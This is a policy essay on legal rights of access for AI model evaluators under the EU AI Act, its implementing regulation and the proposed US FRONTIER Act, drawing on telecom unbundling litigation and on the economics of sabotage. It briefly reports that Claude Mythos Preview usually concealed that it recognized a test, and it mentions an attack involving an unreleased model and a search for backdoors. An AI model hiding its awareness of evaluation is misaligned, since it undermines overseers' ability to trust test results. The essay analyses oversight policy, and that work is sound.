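In the European Union, the European Commission holds the right of access and exercises it through its AI Office. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the documents it has requested from the provider are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

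Article 92 describes the access only briefly. It mentions APIs (the interfaces software uses to send requests to a model) and other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, supplies the detail.

When the Commission demands access under Article 2 of the regulation, it must specify the technical means, tools, components, conditions and time limit. It may also set minimum performance levels, so a lab could not comply by offering an interface so slow that the tests would take months. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while the model is running. It may also ask for every level of access that the lab's employees have, and may order the lab to stop logging what the Commission does.

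Someone who can inspect and modify the state of a running model can presumably read and change its activations, and someone with the weights and the right software can calculate gradients. So although the regulation mentions neither activations nor gradients, on paper it lets the Commission demand at least as much access to a model as level 3 provides. That is more than any evaluator has announced receiving under a contract.

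The lab must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. This would probably rule out a cap of a few hundred prompts a day, or a filter that blocked every question about pathogens during a test of biological risk. A lab could still dispute what counts as material or appropriate. It can also ask for more time under Article 13, although the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation.

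Articles 3 and 4 cover the outside experts the Commission may appoint to do the work. It can recruit them through an open call, keep a standing list, use ordinary procurement, or directly appoint members of its scientific panel. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the lab or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. The lab may object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

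If the Commission applied the 12-month rule strictly, it would lose many of the most experienced candidates. The people who best know how to study a lab from the inside work for organizations such as METR and Apollo, which have just signed agreements with the labs. The rule requires the Commission to take such contracts into account but does not forbid it from appointing these people.

Under Article 5, the Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a preliminary finding that the lab has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, a threat that may persuade a lab about to launch a product more than a fine would.

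A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the lab its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, penalties for a single continuing refusal would take about 600 days to reach $600 million.

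Stalling is also of limited use in avoiding a fine. The Commission normally has five years to impose one, but under Article 10 each request for access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

The powers took effect too recently for any court to have settled what "materially" means. Article 92 and the regulation do not require the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings, and the appointed experts must keep sensitive information confidential. The public could therefore learn less from a compulsory evaluation with full access to the weights than from a redacted METR report.

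### Models that a lab has not released

The EU's power is much weaker before a model reaches the market, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Apollo Research notes that the Hugging Face attack happened well before the main model behind it reached its final version. If the Commission had wanted to examine that model, OpenAI could have replied that it was running an experiment on a model in development, and that Article 92 did not apply.

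It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that a lab's employees use every day for months before release. If they use it to train the next model, the lab can plausibly describe that as research. If they also use it to answer customers' emails or run the payroll, the Commission could argue that this is ordinary business use. The exemption ends when the lab releases the model, and the Commission can then demand access, but that is too late to prevent any harm done during the months of internal use.

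A lab that never releases a model might also avoid the duty to give access. That duty falls on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who places a model on the market or puts an AI system into service under their own name. The exemption for use *before* a model is on the market arguably doesn't protect a model that will never be released, but the Commission would still have to show that an agent working inside the company counts as a system in service. That seems hard to show for an agent that runs only in California. The threat of an interim order to keep the model off the market would also mean little to a lab with no plans to sell it.

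The U.S. House bill avoids most of these problems because its definitions include models that a company merely uses. The verifier's assessment must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and the lab must normally send the Under Secretary a summary of those risks every three months. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the lab to suspend even its internal use of the model.

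Contracts already cover some unreleased models. The Transluce agreement includes at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but bars Transluce from publishing any results about such models.

### Voluntary access and compulsion

The best argument for keeping access voluntary is that agreements have so far produced more access than laws have. The four labs in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took part voluntarily, and because METR organized the exercise by company instead of by model, it did not have to wait for a release. The Commission would have had trouble demanding the same exercise under the AI Act.

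OpenAI's point that nobody has agreed on standards yet also has some merit. Embedded assessment is less than a year old. A legislature that wrote a detailed list of tools and documents into law today would probably get some of it wrong, and the labs would then have a legal reason to offer nothing beyond that list. The FRONTIER Act avoids this with broad wording, and the Commission can tailor each decision to the model, but both approaches leave more room to dispute any particular request.

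Voluntary access can produce unwelcome findings too. In its November assessment, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the March 2024 to October 2025 rate. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. Anthropic let METR publish these findings and broadly agreed with them.

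A later exchange between Anthropic and a House of Commons committee is a good argument for compulsion. The committee's chair wrote to the company about the redactions in the report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The worry about helping rivals is reasonable, but it is mainly a reason not to publish the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could read a verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials without making them public.

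Gyges's broader case against relying on METR is that it has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses, as well as having no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. A law could give evaluators authority that labs can't revoke, but it would not by itself produce more qualified evaluators or change their social ties. A licensing office or the Commission would at first have to recruit from the same small field.

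Beyond voluntary access, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

Even the compulsory schemes give evaluators weaker access rights than the Telecommunications Act gave entrants. A new telephone company could send the incumbent a request on its own initiative, which triggered legal deadlines. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier gets access only after a lab has hired them, and in the EU, an expert gets access only after the Commission has appointed them. Neither law lets an evaluator demand access on their own initiative, even if they have a well-founded suspicion about a particular model.

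## Limits on what a regulator may demand

Even a regulator or verifier with a legal right of access has to justify each demand. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could ask only for what is "reasonably necessary" to its assessment. The European Commission may demand only access that is "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". No court has interpreted either phrase. The equivalent limit in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 depended on the word "impair", and the FCC needed four attempts and ten years to apply it in a way the courts accepted.

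### The seven elements of 1996

Congress let the FCC decide which parts of the network incumbents had to lease, but told it to consider, "at a minimum", two questions. The FCC had to ask whether access to proprietary parts was necessary and, for other parts, whether lack of access would impair an entrant's ability to offer its service. Lawyers call the second question the impairment test.

In August 1996, the FCC ordered incumbents across the country to lease seven elements: the customer's line, the device connecting that line to the wiring in the house, switches, the cables between switches, the signaling networks and databases that route calls, the ordering and billing systems, and operator and directory services. An entrant that wanted anything else could ask its state regulator. The list was so broad that an entrant could lease a complete local network.

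The FCC reached this result by reading "impair" very loosely. An entrant counted as impaired if its service would cost more or work less well without the element, and the only alternatives the FCC considered were other parts of the incumbent's own network. It also took a clause about access "at any technically feasible point" to mean that incumbents must share whatever they technically could.

Incumbents and state regulators sued immediately. *The FCC's Implementation of the 1996 Act* (Beynon, 2000) recounts that an appeals court struck down the FCC's pricing rules in 1997 but accepted its reading of "impair". For the next year and a half, the list looked fairly secure.

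### The Supreme Court's two objections

In *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed the FCC's authority to write national rules but threw out its list of elements. The FCC had ignored whether entrants could build an element themselves or get it from another supplier. It had also treated any increase in cost, however small, as impairment. Justice Scalia gave the example of an entrant whose expected profit falls from 100% of its investment to 99%. That entrant earns less, but it can still provide the service.

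Justice Souter disagreed, arguing that lacking a ladder impairs someone's ability to change a light bulb even if they could stand on a chair instead. Scalia replied that the entrants were more like someone who can already reach the bulb from a ladder by stretching fully and wants a ladder half an inch taller.

The Court told the FCC to apply "some limiting standard, rationally related to the goals of the Act", but did not supply one. The incumbents proposed one based on antitrust law's essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist may have to share something that its rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, opposed this in its *Ex Parte Comments on unbundled network elements* (1999). It argued that courts applying the doctrine usually required a "severe handicap", which is much more than impairment,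 and that they used the doctrine to stop a monopoly from spreading, whereas Congress wanted to break up the local monopoly itself. NTIA recommended restoring all seven elements and finding impairment wherever an entrant would face a nontrivial extra cost or delay, with a stricter test for proprietary elements.

The incumbents lost another argument that bears on AI, their claim that a network element must be physical equipment. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because Congress had defined the term to include features, functions, databases and information, so the ordering software counted as a network element.

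### The revised list of 1999

The FCC published a new list in November 1999. It now considered an entrant impaired if lack of an element "materially" diminished the entrant's ability to provide service, after taking other suppliers into account. The FCC dropped operator and directory services, as well as switches for customers with four or more lines in the densest parts of the 50 largest metropolitan areas, but added other items, such as unused fiber-optic cable. In a companion order, it required incumbents to share the high-frequency part of a copper line, which can carry internet traffic while the incumbent uses the rest for calls.

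The incumbents' trade association challenged the list in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. At the FCC's request, the court put the case on hold while the agency dealt with other petitions. The court did not rule until May 2002, when it sent both orders back to the FCC in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*.

The court's first objection was that nearly all the rules applied everywhere, regardless of local competition. The FCC had found that 47 of the top 50 areas had three or more competitors supplying cables between switches, yet it required incumbents to lease those cables in all of them.

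The word "materially" addressed only the size of the disadvantage, and the court also objected to the kind the FCC had counted. The FCC had noted that one 20,000-line switch costs less than four 5,000-line switches, so a small entrant pays more per customer. But almost any new business has higher unit costs at first. The court wanted the FCC to focus on costs linked in some degree to natural monopoly, meaning a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several.

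The court thought the FCC had barely considered the drawbacks of sharing. If rivals can lease an incumbent's successful innovations at cost and pay nothing for its failures, the incumbent has less reason to innovate. The FCC pointed out that companies had invested heavily since 1996, but the court replied that this was little evidence of how much they would have invested without the sharing rules. It rejected the order on high-frequency sharing because the FCC had disregarded cable companies, which by mid-2001 had 54% of high-speed internet lines, compared with 28% for the telephone-line technology at issue.

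### The third attempt and the retreat

In August 2003, the FCC redefined an entrant as impaired if barriers were likely to make entering a market "uneconomic". It found that entrants serving homes and small businesses were impaired everywhere without the incumbent's switches, mainly because a technician had to rewire each customer's line, which could delay or interrupt service. To allow for local differences, the FCC let state regulators make exceptions, such as for markets with at least three competitors besides the incumbent.

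In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the D.C. Circuit rejected most of this. Congress had given the decision to the FCC, and a federal agency may not pass its decisions to outsiders, even state governments, without authority from Congress. The agency may use outsiders to gather facts or give advice. The judges also found the new test "vague almost to the point of being empty", since the FCC had not specified whether entry had to be uneconomic for an average entrant, the most efficient one or any entrant.

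The FCC had also failed to properly consider narrower solutions. Incumbents had suggested leasing their switches to entrants for a limited period, perhaps 90 days, so that technicians could move lines in batches. The FCC had also refused to consider access that incumbents already sold. Wireless companies were buying connections at ordinary wholesale prices, and the court saw little need to compel cheaper access for firms that were thriving without it.

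The court allowed only a short delay before its ruling took effect, citing the FCC's "failure, after eight years, to develop lawful unbundling rules". Hazlett (2006), a critic of forced sharing, writes in *Rivalrous Telecommunications Networks With and Without Mandatory Sharing* that the ruling and the FCC's decision in June 2004 not to appeal it overturned essentially the whole system.

The FCC's fourth set of rules, released in February 2005, was much narrower. The FCC now considered whether a "reasonably efficient" competitor could enter a market, ignoring any particular entrant's mistakes or special advantages. Incumbents no longer had to lease switches for homes and small businesses, and entrants had 12 months to stop using the ones they had. For high-capacity lines, the FCC used figures that anyone could check. For example, entrants lost the right to lease a line carrying 24 calls at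 once if the incumbent's local building served at least 60,000 business lines and at least four rivals had fiber connections there. If an entrant certified that it still qualified, the incumbent could dispute the claim only after supplying the line.

Both incumbents and entrants sued again. In June 2006, ten years and four months after the Act became law, the D.C. Circuit upheld all the new rules in *Covad Communications Company v. Federal Communications Commission*.

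| FCC rules | When an entrant counted as impaired | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 1996 | Its costs would rise or its quality would fall at all | U.S. Supreme Court rejected the list, January 1999 |
| November 1999 | Its ability to provide service would "materially" diminish | D.C. Circuit sent the rules back, May 2002 |
| August 2003 | Barriers would make entry "uneconomic" | D.C. Circuit rejected most of the rules, March 2004 |
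| February 2005 | Entry would be uneconomic for a "reasonably efficient" competitor | D.C. Circuit upheld the rules, June 2006 |

FCC chairmen blamed the incumbents for the delay. William Kennard complained that too many companies "would rather litigate than compete". Beynon, who advised another FCC commissioner and had worked at a law firm that represented incumbents, conceded that this might be partly true but argued that the FCC's aggressive readings of the Act had also caused delay. Dibadj (2003), in *Competitive Debacle in Local Telephony*, went further, blaming the FCC's "shockingly poor" rules and praising the courts for restraining them. The 1999 list is good evidence for these critics, because the Supreme Court had just told the FCC to narrow its rules and the FCC changed very little. Still, a more modest list would probably not have prevented the lawsuits, since both sides challenged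 even the 2005 rules.

### Necessity in the AI laws

The telephone rulings interpret a different law, so we can only infer how they would apply to AI, but American judges would probably ask similar questions about the phrase "reasonably necessary". An evaluator can almost always learn something more from deeper access, just as an entrant could almost always save some money by leasing. If any gain in confidence made access necessary, the phrase would set no limit on access, and the lack of a limit was the main fault of the FCC's first rules.

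Suppose a verifier can conclude with 95% confidence from prompts alone that a model can't help someone make a pathogen, and reading its activations would raise that to 96%. Such a small gain is a weak reason to demand the activations. The verifier has a much better case when shallower access can't answer the question. For example, when Claude Mythos Preview recognized a test, it usually didn't mention it, so a verifier studying the effect of that recognition would need the model's activations.

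Of the three standards, "reasonably necessary" looks the hardest to meet. NTIA thought a proprietary telephone element was "necessary" only if the service was impossible without it, though the word "reasonably" presumably softens this. "Impair" is easier to meet, since the work need only be significantly worse without the access. The EU's phrase is the loosest, because access can be appropriate to an evaluation's objectives even when something less would do. However, EU law's general principle of proportionality requires authorities to choose the least burdensome of equally effective measures. A lab could use that principle to propose an alternative, so the difference may be small in practice.

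An American regulator would also have less freedom than the FCC had. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, as the D.C. Circuit did in 2006. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), but acknowledged that Congress sometimes leaves agencies discretion through words such as "reasonable".

The 2004 ruling on delegation limits what a regulator could do without new legislation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could hire METR to examine a model and report the facts. But it probably couldn't make METR's verdict binding on a lab, even if it had the authority to issue binding decisions itself. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem because Congress would create the verifiers' role, and the Under Secretary and the courts would keep the power to enforce.

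A lab that already hosts evaluators could reasonably cite the same ruling to argue that compulsion is unnecessary. But the court relied on strong evidence that wireless companies were thriving, and nobody claimed that incumbents could drastically raise their prices. Access that a lab can restrict or decline to renew is a weaker substitute for a legal right.

The FCC's 2005 rules suggest a practical way to reduce disputes. A regulator could set measurable conditions, such as a certain amount of training computation plus internal use of the model, under which a lab must provide white-box access first and contest the demand later. A lab that won its challenge could not take back secrets the evaluator had already learned, as a telephone company could take back a line. This approach therefore suits experiments on the lab's own computers better than handing over copies of the model.

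### Buildings and trade secrets

The US Constitution sets a separate limit by requiring the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. Before 1996, the FCC ordered local telephone companies to make room in their buildings for rivals' equipment (physical collocation), relying on its general power to order "physical connections" between telephone companies. In *Bell Atlantic v. FCC* (1994), the D.C. Circuit held that this power was not clear enough to support such an order, which raised a serious question of whether the government was taking the companies' property and would have to pay for it.

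Congress responded in the 1996 Act by expressly requiring incumbents to accept equipment "necessary" for interconnection or access to network elements. An incumbent could instead offer "virtual" collocation, in which it typically runs the equipment for the rival, if it showed the state regulator that it lacked space or that physical collocation was technically impractical. Beynon reports that the D.C. Circuit still struck down key parts of the FCC's collocation rules in 2000. The FCC had let entrants install equipment that was merely useful for interconnection, and the court thought "necessary" had to mean more than useful.

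An embedded evaluator has to work inside a lab's offices, so a regulator that ordered labs to host evaluators under some general power over business practices might lose in court, as the FCC did in 1994. Even a law that explicitly required labs to host evaluators could be challenged as a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court distinguished this from health and safety inspections that a government requires as a condition of a license or permit. An evaluator's visits look more like safety inspections than union organizing, but the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers, not labs, so it's unclear how well that exception would fit.

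In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can also be property, and that whether using or disclosing them was a taking depended on what the government had promised. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides approved, and it objected when Congress let the agency publish the data and use them to judge other companies' applications. From 1972 to 1978, the law had guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so using or disclosing those data in breach of the guarantee could be a taking. Using or disclosing data submitted after Congress changed the rules in 1978 was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the conditions and chose to apply anyway.

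An AI law is therefore safest if it specifies in advance who will see a lab's information and what they may do with it. The lab retains most of a training method's value if a verifier reads the method and keeps it secret. If the government promised confidentiality and then published the method, the lab would have a strong claim for compensation, possibly for an enormous sum. Regulators should not rely too heavily on the argument that labs accept the law's conditions by choosing to sell their models. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that selling an ordinary product, such as raisins, is not a special government benefit that can justify taking some of the product.

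### Verizon v. Trinko and competition law

An evaluator without a statutory right to access might seek one under general competition law. A customer tried a similar approach against Verizon, the incumbent in New York. In late 1999, rivals complained that Verizon was leaving many of their orders unfilled because of failures in the ordering system it had to share. The FCC and the state regulator investigated. In March 2000, Verizon settled with the FCC, agreeing to pay the US Treasury $3 million, and the state's orders made it liable to its rivals for another $10 million. It also had to meet and report on new performance measures, with further penalties if the problems continued. The FCC ended the settlement that June, after Verizon met its terms, and the state lifted the extra reporting requirements a month later.

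The day after Verizon settled with the FCC, the Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, a New York firm that bought its local phone service from AT&T, sued Verizon on behalf of AT&T's customers. The firm alleged that Verizon filled its own customers' orders first, filled many of its rivals' orders late or not at all, and failed to tell rivals the status of their orders, all to discourage customers from switching to them. It claimed this was illegal monopolization under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. A trial judge dismissed the case, an appeals court revived the antitrust claim, and in January 2004 the US Supreme Court ruled for Verizon.

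Congress left the antitrust laws unchanged when it passed the 1996 Act. Verizon therefore could not claim immunity from them, but a breach of its sharing duties was not automatically an antitrust offense. The firm had to show that Verizon had broken existing antitrust rules, which rarely require a company to help its competitors.

The best precedent for the firm was *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a ski company ended a joint ticket it had voluntarily sold with a smaller rival. The company also refused to sell the rival its lift tickets at full retail price, which suggested that it was giving up immediate profit to damage a competitor. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, and it didn't sell the leased elements to the public, so its poor service to rivals was not evidence of a similar sacrifice.

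The Court also declined to rely on the essential facilities doctrine, which it had never endorsed, reasoning that the doctrine is useless where another law already provides access. Regulators had responded to the ordering failures. Antitrust judges would struggle with a huge number of technical disputes and might punish legitimate conduct by mistake.

Lawyers still treat *Trinko* as a major limit on antitrust claims. Shulman (2010) wrote in *Refusals to Deal* that this area of law had put stringent limits on monopolists until *Trinko*. Law360's *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (2026) cites the decision for the rule that a company may lawfully keep a monopoly it won through a superior product.

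An evaluator would probably have an even weaker case than the law firm. A lab's refusal to admit METR may harm public safety, but METR would struggle to show harm to competition because it is not a rival of the labs. If a lab ended an existing arrangement, METR could point to a history of voluntary cooperation, as the smaller ski company did, but it would still have no competitive harm to show. A company that sells interpretability tools in competition with a lab might have a somewhat stronger case. An access law would make antitrust claims even harder to win, because a court could point out that a regulator already oversees access. Congress would therefore need to put effective penalties in the access law itself.

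### Weights, training data and staff discussions

No court has considered any of the following demands, so the likely outcomes are inferences from the telephone and property cases.

**Full weights.** The Commission's regulation mentions weights, but Article 92 of the AI Act does not. A lab could argue that the Commission has given itself a power the Act does not grant, much as the telephone companies argued about collocation. The Commission would reply that the phrase "other technical means" in Article 92 is broad enough to cover weights, which seems the better reading. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention weights either.

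A demand for a copy of the weights would be the hardest to defend. The lab could offer to let the evaluator read activations, compute gradients and steer the model on the lab's own computers. That would allow nearly all the same experiments with less risk of theft. Under the 2004 telephone ruling, a US regulator could not reject a narrower option with all the same advantages without giving a good reason. A good reason might be that the lab's interface is too limited, that the lab is monitoring the tests, or that the evaluator can't confirm which model is answering. Without such a problem, a court would probably allow the experiments but reject the demand for a copy.

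An evaluator would not need all of a lab's raw training data to check whether a model has already seen the questions in a safety test, because the lab could search the data for those questions and return the matches. But an evaluator looking for a backdoor may not know what to search for, and would then need to explore the data freely.

The Supreme Court's 1999 objection applies here too, because much of a training dataset may come from public web pages that an evaluator can get elsewhere. The case for compelling access is stronger for material only the lab has, such as its records of which pages it selected and any text it generated with its own models. Some of the data may also belong to publishers or contain personal information, which is another reason for a court to prefer letting evaluators search the data on the lab's premises over giving them a copy.

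**Private staff discussions.** A verifier judging whether a lab follows its safety procedures has good reason to read the messages engineers exchanged during an incident. A demand for every employee's messages over several years would be more like the FCC's first list, because much of it would have nothing to do with safety. A court would probably expect the verifier to start with interviews, incident reports and messages from particular channels or dates, and to leave out confidential legal advice.

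The lab would prefer to choose the relevant messages itself. METR's experience with the transcripts OpenAI first selected after the Hugging Face attack is evidence that the lab's selection may not be enough. A verifier could ask for a random sample of messages from the relevant teams to check whether the selection was fair. If the sample included important messages the lab had left out, the verifier would have specific evidence that broader access was reasonably necessary.

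## Why a firm ordered to share has reason to obstruct

A law can specify what a firm must share and a regulator can set the price, but the firm's own staff have to do the sharing. In the telephone network, the incumbent's employees processed an entrant's orders, moved the wires and repaired the faults. If they did this work slowly or badly, some of the entrant's customers would go back to the incumbent. Economists call it sabotage when a firm worsens an access seeker's service by means other than price.

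### When obstruction pays

Suppose an entrant leases a line to serve a household. The incumbent earns a wholesale margin on it, which is the rent minus the cost of providing the line. If poor service drives the household away from the entrant, the incumbent loses that margin, but it may win the household back and earn its retail margin instead. Obstruction therefore pays when:

(share of lost customers who return × retail margin) − wholesale margin > expected penalty

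In an invented example, the incumbent earns a margin of $15 a month on each retail line and $2 on each line it leases to an entrant. Of the customers the entrant loses, 60% return to the incumbent and the rest switch to a company with its own network. For each line the entrant loses, the incumbent gains an average of $9 a month in retail margin (60% of $15) and gives up $2 in wholesale margin, for a net gain of $7. A regulator that caught only one case in ten would have to fine the incumbent more than $70 per line for each month of extra profit to make obstruction unprofitable.

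The formula predicts no sabotage if wholesale business is profitable enough. In the example, a wholesale margin of $9 would wipe out the gain. Sappington and Weisman (2005), in *Self-Sabotage*, cite earlier models in which a supplier may not sabotage its rivals for this reason. The Telecommunications Act weakened this incentive by tying wholesale prices to cost. Low prices made entry affordable but left the incumbent with little wholesale profit to lose when an entrant's customer left.

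Beard, Kaserman and Mayo (2001), in *Regulation, Vertical Integration and Sabotage*, found that a supplier has an incentive to obstruct a rival only when regulation holds down the price of what the rival must buy from it. A supplier that can set its own price would presumably do better to raise it, since a higher price also hurts rivals and brings in money.

Economides (1998) reached a more pessimistic result in *The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist*. In his model, several firms sell the same service and choose how much to sell. One of them belongs to the monopolist that supplies them all. When the monopolist raises its rivals' costs, they sell less, its own retail arm sells more, and the retail price rises. Economides found that this is profitable whatever the wholesale margin, and that the monopolist keeps raising its rivals' costs until they go out of business.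 When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, this is profitable even if the monopolist's retail arm is less efficient than its rivals.

The two results differ because Economides also counts the higher price the monopolist can charge its existing customers. With straight-line demand and equally efficient firms, half of the rivals' lost sales go to the monopolist, and the price rise earns it exactly as much as those extra sales. Its total gain for each sale the rivals lose is then the full retail margin minus the wholesale margin, or $13 in the example. This gain is positive whenever rivals are in business, because they can survive only if the retail price covers the access price and their other costs.

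The simple formula is a better guide where a regulator also fixes the retail price, as states did for much household service, because the incumbent then can't charge its existing customers more. Economides also assumed that sabotage costs nothing to carry out and goes unpunished. In *Killing the Goose That May Have Laid the Golden Egg*, Mandy (2000) concluded that theory alone can't show whether sabotage is profitable. Using data on the US telephone industry, he judged sabotage likely unless policy gave incumbents a reason to avoid it.

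The incentive to sabotage a rival also depends on the method. According to *Incentives for sabotage in vertically related industries* (Mandy and Sappington, 2007), raising a rival's costs is typically profitable. Making the rival's product less attractive is often profitable when firms compete over how much to sell, but not when they compete on price. A plausible reason is that a rival with a worse product cuts its price, which forces the incumbent to cut its own.

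An incumbent also has no reason to raise costs for every seller, including its own retail arm, at least in the linear version of Economides's model. If its ordering system fails its own salespeople as often as it fails entrants, the cause is more likely to be incompetence than obstruction.

### Long-distance entry as a reward

A regulator has to know how well the firm could have performed in order to set a penalty. Schwartz (1997), in *Competitive Implications of Bell Operating Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Services*, argues that regulators can protect an established arrangement reasonably well but are much worse at forcing a firm to build a new one quickly. Nobody outside the firm knows how long a new ordering system should take to build, so the firm can plausibly deny that it is stalling. Shiman and Rosenworcel (2001), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Section 271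 Five Years After the Telecommunications Act*, compare the task to a massive engineering project, because incumbents had designed their systems only for internal use.

A reward partly solves this problem, because a firm that wants it will use its own knowledge to finish sooner. Section 271 of the 1996 Act offered the Bell companies permission to sell long-distance service in their home states as a reward. Besides meeting the checklist, a company generally had to have a working competitor and run the new business through a separate affiliate. The FCC also had to find that the company's entry served the public interest, and had 90 days to decide on each application. The Justice Department, whose advice carried substantial weight, wanted the local market to be "irreversibly" open first.

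With the reward in place, obstruction was profitable only if it brought in more than the expected penalty plus the long-distance profit that a Bell company would lose by waiting. Schwartz thought that granting the reward too early would not only waste it but also strengthen the motive to obstruct, because a Bell company that already sold long distance could offer both services on one bill and would gain more by preventing rivals from doing the same.

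Critics called section 271 redundant because every incumbent already had a legal duty to share. GTE, the largest local company outside the Bell group, provides a test of that claim. It had the same duty but could sell long distance whether or not it cooperated. If the duty alone were enough, GTE should have treated entrants much as the Bell companies did.

### Mini's comparison of GTE and the Bell companies

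Mini (2001), in *The Role of Incentives for Opening Monopoly Markets*, compared how GTE and the Bell companies negotiated with AT&T, which was trying to enter local markets across the country. His sample covers 23 of GTE's 28 states. In 22 of them AT&T also negotiated with a Bell company, so he could compare two incumbents facing the same entrant and the same state regulator. All the negotiations ended in arbitration.

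| Measure | Bell companies | GTE |
|---|---|---|
| Approved agreement with AT&T by March 1999 (22 states) | 20 | 12 |
| Average time to agreement where both reached one (12 states) | 414 days | 657 days |
| Estimated time to agreement, allowing for unfinished negotiations | 462 days | 853 days |
| States where the company sued too early (22 states) | 3 | 16 |
| States where it offered the smaller resale discount for homes (18 states) | 3 | 15 |
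| States where it offered the smaller resale discount for businesses (18 states) | 5 | 13 |
| Cases where it asked the higher price, relative to cost, for lines or switching (23 cases) | 6 | 17 |

The 853-day estimate treats each unfinished negotiation as lasting at least as long as it already had. A lawsuit counted as too early if the company filed it before the state regulator's final order, since the Act allowed challenges only after that. The table omits a 17th early suit, which GTE filed in Hawaii and later withdrew, because no Bell company operated there. Courts dismissed 13 of the other 16, and Mini found no sign that the suits lengthened negotiations. He suggests they may have discouraged AT&T by signaling that no agreement would be final.

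A resale discount is the amount an entrant saves when it buys the incumbent's finished service to sell under its own name. Schwartz reported that, in an earlier version of the study, GTE offered an average of 8% off the household bill and the Bell companies offered 13%. For lines and switching, Mini compared each price with an estimate of the company's costs, because rural lines cost more than urban ones. The estimates came from a model that consultants had built for the long-distance companies AT&T and MCI. Errors in the model would distort the comparison only if they were different for GTE than for the Bell companies. The result for lines alone (11 of 16) could easily be due to chance, but the combined result for lines and switching is statistically significant.

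In states where GTE offered a smaller resale discount, arbitrators tended to order smaller discounts from both GTE and the Bell company. GTE did not get better terms than the Bell companies, even though its demands were tougher. Mini's explanation is that regulators knew GTE was readier to fight and didn't want to treat two large incumbents very differently. If so, GTE's resistance also made it harder for entrants to compete in the Bell companies' territory.

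Mini then looked at how much entry had occurred by the end of 1998. The Bell companies had leased or resold a larger share of their lines in most states, but their territories were also larger and more urban. After he adjusted for size, density, prices and long-distance calling, Bell territories still had more resale to businesses and more entrants' equipment in incumbents' buildings. The difference in resale to households disappeared, but incumbents had resold only about 1% of household lines, so there was little to measure.

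### Other explanations for GTE's behavior

Mini couldn't rule out that AT&T pursued the Bell companies harder because their territories were more attractive, but he gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the whole gap. AT&T usually sent its requests to both companies within days of each other, and it did not demand systematically tougher prices from either. Where the two territories were fairly similar, the Bell company still reached agreement sooner, by two months in California and six in Texas. Without the reward, a Bell company with more profitable customers would also have had more reason to resist.

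AT&T also had a motive to stall the Bell companies, since an agreement brought them closer to competing with AT&T in long distance. That would have made the Bell negotiations slower, but they were faster.

GTE may simply have been a more combative company, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Mini found little evidence that GTE was more combative before 1996, but Schwartz notes that this finding rested on conversations with industry experts and regulators. The data on entry help a little because they include Sprint, another incumbent without the reward, which also faced less entry by competitors than the Bell companies did in most states. The negotiation results, however, still depend on GTE alone.

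AT&T helped pay for the study and supplied data, and Schwartz, who defended section 271 for the government, supervised Mini's dissertation. These ties are a reason for some caution, though many of the measures are dates and court filings that GTE could have disputed.

The study is good evidence that a reward reduces open resistance, but it does not measure hidden sabotage, such as slow repairs after the contract is signed. Even with the reward, the Bell companies were slow to cooperate, taking an estimated 462 days when the Act's deadlines suggest roughly ten months.

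### What happened after a company won the reward

The FCC rejected five applications before it approved the first, from Bell Atlantic (now Verizon) in New York, in December 1999. To win approval, the company had agreed to let the accounting firm KPMG test its ordering system and promised a "self-effectuating system to prevent backsliding", according to the Florida Public Service Commission.

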